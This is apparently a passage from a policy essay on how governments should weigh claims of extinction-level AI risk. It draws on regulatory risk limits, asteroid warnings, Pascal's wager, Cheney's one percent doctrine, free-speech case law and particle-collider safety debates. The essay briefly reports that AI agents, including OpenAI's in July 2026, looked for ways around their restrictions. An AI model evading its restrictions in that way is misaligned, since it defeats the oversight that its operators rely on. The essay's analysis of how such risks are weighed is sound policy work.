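When the limits are extended to 8 billion deaths, they no longer separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A proportional limit would require that an activity cause extinction less than once in 800 billion years. Nobody could gather evidence that an activity meets that limit, since the universe is about 14 billion years old. The chance of a planet-killing asteroid, a natural risk that regulators cannot prohibit, is about 1 in 150 million a year, more than 5,000 times the limit.

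If the 0.4% baseline risk in the invented case is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to 1 in 2,500 a year, which is 320 million times the proportional limit. The six-month cap reduces it only to 314 million times the limit. A government that applied the limit would find both risks intolerable and would move on to a permanent ban, even though it could not show that the ban would meet the limit either.

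The Dutch formula also fails to exclude absurd claims. If the stranger's five-dollar threat concerns the coming year, its probability of 1 in a quadrillion is about 64 million times the formula's limit. The proportional limit would at least allow the government to ignore him.

Extending the British figure in proportion amounts to using expected value, because it allows each site the same 0.01 expected deaths a year however large the accident. The Dutch formula gives each death more weight when many people die together, while a bounded scale gives it less. There are decent reasons to be stricter about larger industrial accidents, which can overwhelm hospitals and, as the NRC observed about damaged reactor cores, erode public confidence in a whole industry. But those reasons are about how survivors cope, so they don't help determine how steeply the limit should fall when nobody survives.

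The NRC had a milder form of the problem. Its 1986 policy suggested that a large release of radiation should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but didn't define "large". Staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to support, and the commission let them stop.

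### The asteroid rule

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A sister group starts planning possible deflection missions only if the object is also wider than about 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. Neither the warning nor the planning obliges any government to launch a mission.

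Observers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated it was 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. In late January 2025, its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 0.01% less than a week later.

Rises and falls of this kind are normal. Astronomers calculate the range of paths that an asteroid might take, and each new observation narrows the range. As long as Earth is still inside, it takes up a growing share of the range, so the estimated probability of impact rises. Once an observation rules out the paths that hit Earth, the probability drops sharply. A 1% warning threshold therefore produces many false alarms, which is tolerable because a warning takes little effort and more observations usually show whether the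 asteroid will hit.

A government watching AI acceleration can also take cheap steps before expensive ones, but it can't count on getting conclusive evidence. METR was still unsure of Anthropic's pace after eleven weeks inside the company. Companies also control access to much of the evidence, whereas anyone with a good enough telescope can observe an asteroid.

The 1% threshold would also be far too high for extinction risks. The baseline risk in the invented case is 0.4%, and an asteroid ten kilometres wide with the same chance of hitting Earth wouldn't trigger a warning under the rule as written. Astronomers would raise the alarm anyway. They also rate objects on the Palermo scale, which compares the chance of an impact with the background chance that something at least as large will hit before the same date. For an asteroid that size, the background chance is about 1 in 15 million per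 decade, so a 0.4% risk over ten years is about 60,000 times the background.

### What carries over to AI

Regulators based the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft on the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with around a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 types of potentially catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of the risk from systems. The 100 was a guess, but airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators can detect a bad guess from the accident record and correct it.

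Nothing similar exists for AI and extinction. The closest precedent is sabotage, which the NRC left out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It promised to keep that risk very low by other means. AI systems that look for ways around their restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, are more like saboteurs than like equipment that wears out. Before 1975, when nobody had a method for calculating reactor risk, regulators assumed that severe accidents could happen and required several independent barriers against them. A government can require the same of AI laboratories without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

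Small risk thresholds are also easier to accept when the same kind of risk comes up many times. A country can tolerate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage per reactor because it survives the occasional accident and learns from it. Banning one harmless dye costs little, and over hundreds of dyes the mistaken bans and mistaken approvals average out. In the invented case, the government decides only once, and it could never learn from the loss.

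Of regulators' practices, giving public reasons carries over best to AI warnings, though regulators have a mixed record of doing it. Comparing a risk with that of eating peanuts, or with the other risks of living near a power plant, lets citizens judge for themselves whether a threshold is reasonable. The Palermo scale suggests a similar test for extinction, in which a government ignores a claimed risk if it is well below the natural background risk. That test would exclude the stranger's claim, at 1 in a quadrillion, but not the cap. The "below regulatory concern" policy also rested on a comparison, with natural radiation, but it collapsed because people objected to what the commission would let happen to them without their consent.

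In the benzene case, Stevens wrote that if OSHA set the limit at 5 parts per million, it could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less. The agency could then keep checking its assumptions and would have the evidence to lower the limit if it had set it too high. The same approach would suit AI, where a government could apply its risk cutoff to research caps but keep reporting rules in force for risks below it.

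## What if restricting AI research also risks an enormous loss?

In the invented case so far, the six-month cap is expensive but safe, because it can only lower the risk of catastrophe. Opponents of restrictions say that slowing AI research could itself cause an enormous loss. If both sides can describe a disaster, a government cannot choose between them just by avoiding the worst outcome anyone mentions.

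### The many-gods objection

Pascal's wager has the same weakness. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal that an imam could argue the same way. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, the wager supports both religions equally well. If a third saves only sceptics, unbelief is just as good a bet, because any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggests a rival that isn't a god, a supreme pleasure machine that rewards people whatever they believe.

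Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, thinks this version proves too much. Duncan imagines an urn with a million marbles, only one of them white. One lottery ticket wins infinite happiness if a black marble is drawn, and another wins it if the white marble is drawn. Both tickets have infinite expected value, yet everyone should take the first. Duncan instead gives salvation a finite value, which can be as large as anyone likes. Worldly costs and pleasures then hardly matter, and believing is better than not believing only if the god who rewards belief is more probable than the god who rewards doubt.

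Duncan doesn't think anyone can make that comparison. Scripture gives the Christian god a little support, but a god who withholds evidence and then saves people for not believing without it is slightly less unjust than one who saves them for believing anyway. Both gods are so improbable that their probabilities differ by at most a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Duncan doubts that people can detect a difference of 0.001%, so the wager gives no answer.

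The philosopher Neil Manson applied the objection to environmental policy in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe the rule he criticized, which he called the catastrophe principle. Under this rule, the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough reason to take precautions. Manson objected that there is always a possibility that the precautions will cause a catastrophe too, so the rule both demands and forbids them.

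The obvious fix is to require some evidence before a threat counts. But Turner and Hartzell point out that a demanding standard of evidence would keep the rule from applying when the science is uncertain, which is when its supporters want it to apply.

### What could go wrong with a cap

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed argument that delaying superintelligence leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

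In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

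The 97% also comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom's model includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better, usually for less than ten years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent.

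Bostrom's argument is a serious problem for the cap if only people alive today count. The cap saves 640,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, but about 31 million people die every six months. The cap therefore loses more lives than it saves if there is more than about a 2% chance that it delays the end of ordinary deaths by the full six months. The warning has only a 10% chance of being true, so that chance exceeds 2% if a true warning has more than a one-in-five chance of leading to medicine that ends ordinary deaths.

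The result changes if we count future people. Even in the most modest future considered earlier, with 10^12 lives, the cap would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than would be lost to the delay if that loss were certain. Bostrom deliberately considers only existing people, and cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. He opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

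The US government's main argument is about China. On 14 September, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported President Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins. Two days earlier, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had joined Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 26 September, Trump said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to hoaxes, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he opposed any rules that would "control and stifle" it.

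In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Some members of Congress disagree with Trump. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

In his statements, Trump doesn't say how likely defeat is or how bad it would be. He also says the United States is "leading China by a lot", which weakens the case against a short cap, since a country with a long lead can spare six months. If Amodei is right that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, a cap in one country could use up most or all of it. Even then, losing the lead would be as bad as an existential catastrophe only if the rival gained permanent control, or took less care and caused the same AI catastrophe.

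A race could also start a war. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead in AI could provoke international conflict. People can cite this risk to argue for or against a cap, which might calm a rival who feared being left behind, or might give that rival a chance at the decisive lead and so alarm everyone else.

The remaining fear is that restrictions could lead to permanent tyranny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of rapid progress, not of emergency controls. But enforcing a cap means giving officials the power to inspect laboratories and decide who may do research, and officials who kept that power after the emergency would be well placed to control superintelligence themselves. A permanent tyranny would be an existential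 catastrophe under the definition used here.

### Do the claims cancel?

Suppose the cap has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, which could happen through defeat, war or tyranny. If 50,000 governments faced this decision in separate worlds, 200 of those worlds would end in catastrophe without the cap. With it, 196 still would, and the cap would cause one in another five, for a total of 201. The cap would then raise the risk by 1 in 50,000, and each government would also have paid $300 billion.

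If 10^17 future lives are at stake, counting the risk from restricting research changes the cap's expected effect from saving 8 trillion lives to losing 2 trillion. Assuming more future lives only makes both numbers bigger. As in Duncan's version of the wager, the better choice then depends on which catastrophe is more probable, not on the size of the stakes.

A chance smaller than 1 in 10,000 can also defeat the cap, because the cap still has to be worth its cost:

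| How the government counts losses | Chance of causing a catastrophe at which the cap stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10^12 future lives | About 1 in 12,500 |
| Everyone alive today | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Bounded scale, K = 1 billion | About 1 in 18,000 |
| Living Americans only | About 1 in 82,000 |

Ignoring small probabilities can make this worse. Suppose the government uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and ignores any less likely event that only the cap would cause or prevent. It would count the harm in full but treat the benefit, which has a probability of 1 in 12,500, as zero. If an analyst then revised the probability of the harm to 1 in 10,001, the government would ignore both. A bounded scale avoids this sudden change.

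The two claims would cancel exactly only if their probabilities and sizes matched, and nothing guarantees that. Estimating the harm takes a chain of steps like the one behind the benefit. These numbers are also invented:

| Step | Catastrophe the cap prevents | Catastrophe the cap causes |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is true | 10% | 10% |
| What follows | 4% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance that a rival takes the lead because of the cap |
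| Last step | The cap averts 2% of that risk | 1% chance that the rival's lead ends in permanent loss |
| Result | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both chains start with the same 10% chance that the warning is true, because a rival gains a decisive advantage from the research loop only if the loop can sustain itself. If that chance is 5% instead, the benefit falls to 1 in 25,000 and the harm to 1 in 20,000, so the cap still does more harm than good. More evidence about acceleration, such as METR's measurements, therefore can't settle this version of the dispute. The government needs to know whether a rival would overtake within six months, whether it would then slow down too, and how much safety work a cap would add. Tyranny and war have their own chains, and some of their steps may not depend on the warning being true, since officials could abuse their powers even after a false alarm.

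The comparison with the gods fails here because a government can investigate these questions. It can estimate how far behind a rival is, and a legislature can check whether a law makes emergency powers expire. But the two results in the table differ by only 0.002 percentage points, and any input could be wrong by a factor of ten. I think a government in this position should admit that it doesn't know which catastrophe is more likely.

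Some responses are still better than others despite that uncertainty. If a government considers the two risks equal, they cancel out, and the certain $300 billion cost is a reason not to impose the cap. Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up a risky activity from making it safer, and the opposing claims are mostly objections to giving it up. Reporting rules and embedded auditors delay few cures and reduce a country's lead only a little. If they prevent any catastrophes at all, a rival claim that cancels the benefit would have to be much more speculative.

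### Choosing between several catastrophes

Even if each claim had a reliable probability, weighing each one separately against the cost of action could give the wrong answer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why with an example of two disasters that are certain to happen at a future date. Each would halve consumption, the amount people have to live on, and preventing either one would cost 35% of consumption both today and at that date.

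Considered alone, each prevention is worth its price. With both disasters coming, people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one of them. Here is what happens when a society starts with consumption of 100:

| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42 | 42 | −4.73 |

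Welfare is better when it is closer to zero, so the society should prevent one disaster and accept the other. Paying to prevent one leaves people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either disaster alone, but only 60%, not 80%, to prevent both. If they have already given up 40% to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs.

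Starting with the worst threat and working down the list doesn't solve the problem. In an example with three disasters, the benefit of preventing the first is far above its cost, while the benefits of preventing the other two are only a little above theirs. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but the best choice overall is to prevent the other two and leave the first. Martin and Pindyck considered seven threats, including a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes, and found that the set worth averting also depends on how averse people are to risk and how patient they are. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces this result.

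The model measures disasters by lost consumption, so it doesn't assign a value to extinction. The cap, about 1% of a year's output, is also small by the model's standards. But Martin and Pindyck note that many small projects can interact as much as a few large ones. If a government answered 100 unrelated warnings with a $300 billion restriction each, and each restriction passed its own cost-benefit test, the restrictions would together cost a year's output.

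Their framework also allows one policy to affect several threats. Measures against nuclear terrorism, for example, might also help prevent bioterrorism. The cap may instead lower one risk and raise another, so the government should judge it together with any measure that would limit the harm. Chan and colleagues recommend international agreements that would let countries pace AI progress without fear of falling behind. Suppose such an agreement cut the chance that the cap causes a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Together, the cap and the agreement would then lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 17,000. That reduction would justify both policies for a government that counts everyone alive today, but not for one that counts only Americans.

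Trump said after his September summit with Xi Jinping that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this. Neither is close to an agreement on the pace of research, so for now the United States would have to assume, when judging a cap on research, that China will continue its own.

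## Could any claimed catastrophe justify any intrusion?

At the end of Balfour's dialogue, the mugger warns Pascal's descendant that he "might even have to commit murder" if murder is the act least likely to destroy humanity. A government that reasoned the same way could enforce its conclusions with police, prisons and an army, and anyone could bring it a claim of catastrophe. The arithmetic that justifies a cap on AI research could also justify searching homes, jailing critics or invading another country.

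### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, US intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the country had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response". He added that the issue was the response, not the analysis.

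An expected-value calculation would already have justified a large effort. If the bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it means 1,000 expected deaths, and a government that values each life at $13 million should spend up to $13 billion to remove the risk. Cheney's rule treats the 1% chance as a certainty, so it allows $1.3 trillion. It also gives officials no reason to find out whether the true probability is 1% or 90%, since the response is the same.

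In the invented case, the doctrine's result depends on whether officials apply it to each probability separately or to their product. The warning has a 10% chance of being true, and a true warning has a 4% chance of leading to catastrophe. Both probabilities are above 1%, so officials who apply the doctrine to each one treat both as certain. This raises the baseline risk from 0.4% to 100% and the cap's value to living Americans 250-fold, to about $88 trillion. If officials multiply the probabilities first, they get 0.4%, which is below 1%, so the doctrine doesn't apply.

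Suskind argues that this doctrine shaped the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. That is hard to prove, because the government publicly claimed far more than a 1% chance. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. American inspectors later found no stockpiles, and the war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Whatever role the doctrine played, officials who have agreed to act as if a threat were certain have little reason to correct colleagues who say it is certain. The invasion also carried more than a 1% chance of disaster, so the doctrine required Cheney to treat that disaster as certain too.

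### Gravity and improbability

American judges once made expected value part of free speech law. In 1949 a New York jury convicted Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the US Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors did not accuse them of planning any particular attack. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) by six votes to two.

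Earlier decisions had let the government punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, reinterpreted that test, saying that courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction. Vinson took the phrase from Learned Hand, the appeals judge in the case, who had used similar arithmetic in 1947 to decide when the owner of a barge was negligent.

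The formula works well for barges because the worst loss is a barge and its cargo. The overthrow of the government is a much larger loss, and Vinson thought Congress could act against an attempt even if it was doomed because the plotters lacked numbers or power. The improbability therefore barely affected the result. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that American Communists had failed to win over the public and posed little threat. After the ruling, prosecutors charged more than a hundred other party officials.

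The Court retreated in stages. In 1957 it ruled that the same law did not cover the teaching of abstract doctrine. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it unanimously threw out a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they aim to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it.

*Brandenburg* requires the same probability of harm however grave the harm is, so a prosecutor gains nothing by describing a bigger disaster. Under *Dennis*, the worse the evil, the less probable it has to be before the government may act.

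The *Brandenburg* rule would be far too strict for most safety regulation. A 0.4% risk isn't "likely", and nobody wants dam inspectors to wait until a collapse is imminent. Such a high bar makes sense for speech because listeners can reject what they hear and governments are always tempted to silence their opponents. A cap on AI research mainly restricts what companies do with their computers. An order forbidding researchers to publish would come much closer to restricting the speech *Brandenburg* protects.

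Courts can still apply the older reasoning, even to speech, when the claimed disaster is large enough. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Warren agreed, reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would harm the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to a nuclear war that killed everyone. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

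### Particle colliders and the end of the Earth

Physicists have faced the purest version of this problem, a claim that an experiment might destroy the planet. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Under one speculative theory, such collisions could produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a rare type of quark. If it were stable and negatively charged, it might pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter.

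The physicist Frank Wilczek called this "not plausible", but his comments set off a surge of press inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). A panel of four physicists, including Wilczek, then reported that theory "firmly excluded" the disaster. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The panel saw no reason to delay the collider. A separate group at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, also concluded that the collider was safe.

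Both groups used the evidence from nature to calculate upper limits on the risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, restated those limits as expected deaths. The CERN group's main limit was a 1 in 50 million chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. With 6 billion people alive, that allows up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit was 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000. These are upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk could be zero. But a laboratory that could only show that its expected death toll was below 60,000 would not get permission to open.

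Some of the reassurance was wrong. The CERN group said its upper limit on the risk, 1 in 50 million per decade, implied that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. Over that time the limit adds up to 1, so it is consistent with the near-certain destruction of the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the panel's claims that its limits were adequate, the panel withdrew them and relied on theory instead. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval on the revised argument.

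Physicists have also invented their own limits for acceptable risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have cancelled the test if the chance had been above three in a million. The scientists' analysis contained no such number, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.

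Kent wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to consult experts with no stake in the experiment. He calculated that consistency with the policy on radiation hazards would require a yearly risk of about 1 in a quadrillion or less, even if future generations count for nothing. That is millions of times lower than the yearly chance of a planet-killing asteroid. The government in an earlier example gave the same probability to the claim of the stranger who wanted five dollars, so a government that enforced Kent's limit on every claim would have to take the stranger seriously.

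Opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider went to court because they feared it would create a black hole. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008, but the judge dismissed the case because the American share of the project was too small to give her jurisdiction. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that they could not sue, both because they had shown no credible threat and because the US government did not control the collider, so an order against the government would not have prevented the harm they feared. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to order a halt.

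Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to the underlying question when it rejected a similar complaint in 2010. It held that, however large the alleged harm, the complainant had to explain how it could come about, and that general distrust of the laws of physics wasn't enough. This rule excludes the mugger's claim, which comes with no mechanism, but it would not exclude the AI warnings, since Chan and colleagues devote most of their paper to the mechanism.

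### When the safety argument is wrong

The courts left open how far anyone should trust a safety report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

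Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

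The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one.

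The collider's safety case did turn out to have a flaw. The survival of the Earth and Moon is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if such collisions destroyed planets, only people on the planets that survived would be around to assess the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still found a yearly risk below 1 in a trillion, so the conclusion held, though nobody knew it would when the collider started.

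Claims of extreme safety are very weak evidence by themselves. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that some assumption behind that figure is wrong must be far greater.

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first helps. Mangano and a colleague argued that black holes would evaporate at once, that any that lasted would probably keep their electric charge, and that any that lasted and lost their charge would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the arguments share authors and some physics, so all three failing would be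 more likely than that. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposes giving one group the job of playing devil's advocate, because scientists normally dismiss ideas with a 1% chance of being right, and here even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming.

An AI company could make the same mistake as the physicists. Suppose it calculates that its automated research has a 1 in a billion chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The theory of AI is much weaker than the theory of gravity, so a regulator might give the company's argument a 10% chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, use the 0.4% risk from the invented case. The total risk would then be 1 in 2,500, which is 400,000 times the company's figure.

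The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, but there is an even chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 0.4% if it is, the overall probability is about 50%.

Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the risks balance. Balfour's mugger can answer that the two risks are unlikely to balance exactly. The last term in the formula, the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, gives more useful protection. That probability is extremely small for a pencil. It might not be for a new kind of particle collision, and it is larger still for AI systems that already evade their restrictions.

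Nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. With 8 billion people alive, a total risk of 1 in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, or $104 billion at $13 million per death, which is enough to justify cancelling almost any physics experiment. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about 1 in a billion, or eight expected deaths. An opponent and a supporter of the collider could therefore accept the same formula and error rate but reach opposite conclusions because they guess different values for the risk given a flaw.

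### Why larger claims deserve less belief

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which society should take it seriously. It responds to the objection that this would prohibit almost anything by pointing out that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That response works for now, but it depends on the probabilities people claim, and people who want government action have a reason to claim high ones if doing so can trigger it.

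Suppose 2,000 people bring warnings to a government. Of the 1,000 who are honest, 900 describe a danger to hundreds of people, 99 to thousands and one to everybody. The other 1,000 exaggerate and say that everybody will die, because that gets the most attention. Every warning about hundreds of people is then true, but only 1 of the 1,001 warnings about everybody is.

A government should therefore believe the largest claims least, even though nobody has shown that extinction is impossible. But in this example the discount isn't big enough to change a decision based on expected value, because belief falls about a thousandfold while the number of lives at stake rises by a factor of millions. Belief has to fall at least as fast as the stakes rise to stop a mugger.

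In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an adjustment that does this. He combines a rough estimate of an action's value with a prior, which is what one would expect from similar actions before seeing the estimate, weighting each by its precision. By the same reasoning, a restaurant with three five-star reviews is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants aren't perfect. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out the mathematics.

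In Karnofsky's example, the value of ordinary actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action has a value of X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1)

| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error grows with the claim | Adjusted value if the error stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
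| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 500,000 |

In the middle column, a claim's value falls as its size increases past 1, so a mugger who threatens a million people has a weaker case than one who threatens ten. In the last column, good evidence keeps the error small, and the claim retains half its value however large it is.

This gives officials a reason to treat an AI acceleration warning's claims about research speed differently from its claims about future lives. METR's measurements narrow the uncertainty about how fast research is speeding up. Nothing comparable supports the number of future lives, so an advocate who raises it from 10^17 to 10^52 should not get a larger response. As a rule of thumb, Karnofsky requires more evidence when someone asks him for more action. A government following that rule would need much better evidence for a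 research cap than for reporting rules.

### Where the adjustment fails

Karnofsky admits that someone with too strong a prior will ignore new evidence. *Pascal's Muggle*, a follow-up to the original mugging puzzle, gives an extreme example. A stranger offers to save an unimaginable number of lives for five dollars. Someone who lowers the probability that the offer is real in proportion to the number of lives will make it so small that no evidence could raise it. Even after the stranger snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear, this person must still insist that it is a trick.

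Real inventions can also fall far outside past experience. The heaviest conventional bombs of the Second World War weighed about ten tons, while the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of explosive. An official who expected new bombs to fall within a narrow bell curve based on earlier ones would have dismissed the physicists who predicted it. A rough prediction of such a large force would have persuaded that official less than a prediction of a modest one.

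Ord raised this objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but said that a normal or log-normal distribution is the wrong prior for cases like the mugger's or the collider's. If the prior has fat tails, like those in Weitzman's theorem, extreme outcomes keep enough probability for a large claim to matter.

Ord was defending his collider paper, which Karnofsky had already criticised for the way it allowed for its own errors. Ord and colleagues assumed a 90% chance that their own approach was wrong and still got a risk of about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the safety report's figure. Karnofsky thinks such discounts look cautious but are usually far too small, because people pick them without asking how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from ordinary experience. He has a point about the method, but the dispute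 is really about the prior, since the risk that remains when a safety argument fails is what a sensible person would have believed without the argument. Ord and colleagues put this remaining risk at 1 in 1,000 as an illustration, and Karnofsky would presumably want a reason for that figure.

Small changes in the prior can also produce large differences. David Barry, another commenter, took an estimate that a health charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that it came from the top 5% of such charities. He calculated that a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and for $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Nobody knows which spread is right even for charities, which have existed for centuries, let alone for technologies that might end humanity.

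The adjustment is least needed if the government counts only people now alive, because an advocate can then exaggerate only the probability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the simplest response, which is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post concedes that this won't eliminate every reckless gamble. This response also doesn't help with speakers who are neither lying nor obviously mistaken.

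In a comment, Amodei interpreted the post to mean that maximising expected value is fine as a goal but often misleading as a working method, because the calculations are too hard to do. Fifteen years later, governments face the same difficulty when they assess his company's warnings.

### Regulators who overestimate

Most proposals for handling such claims assume the danger is underestimating the risk. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the same assumption in *Dark Speculation*, but also ask what happens if a regulator badly overestimates a catastrophe.

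Carpenter and colleagues propose an exercise for AI modelled on one run by the US Treasury, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one of the Treasury's scenarios, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium on a Tuesday morning, and the instructions give the street corner and the wind direction. For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would publish the results and start on another story.

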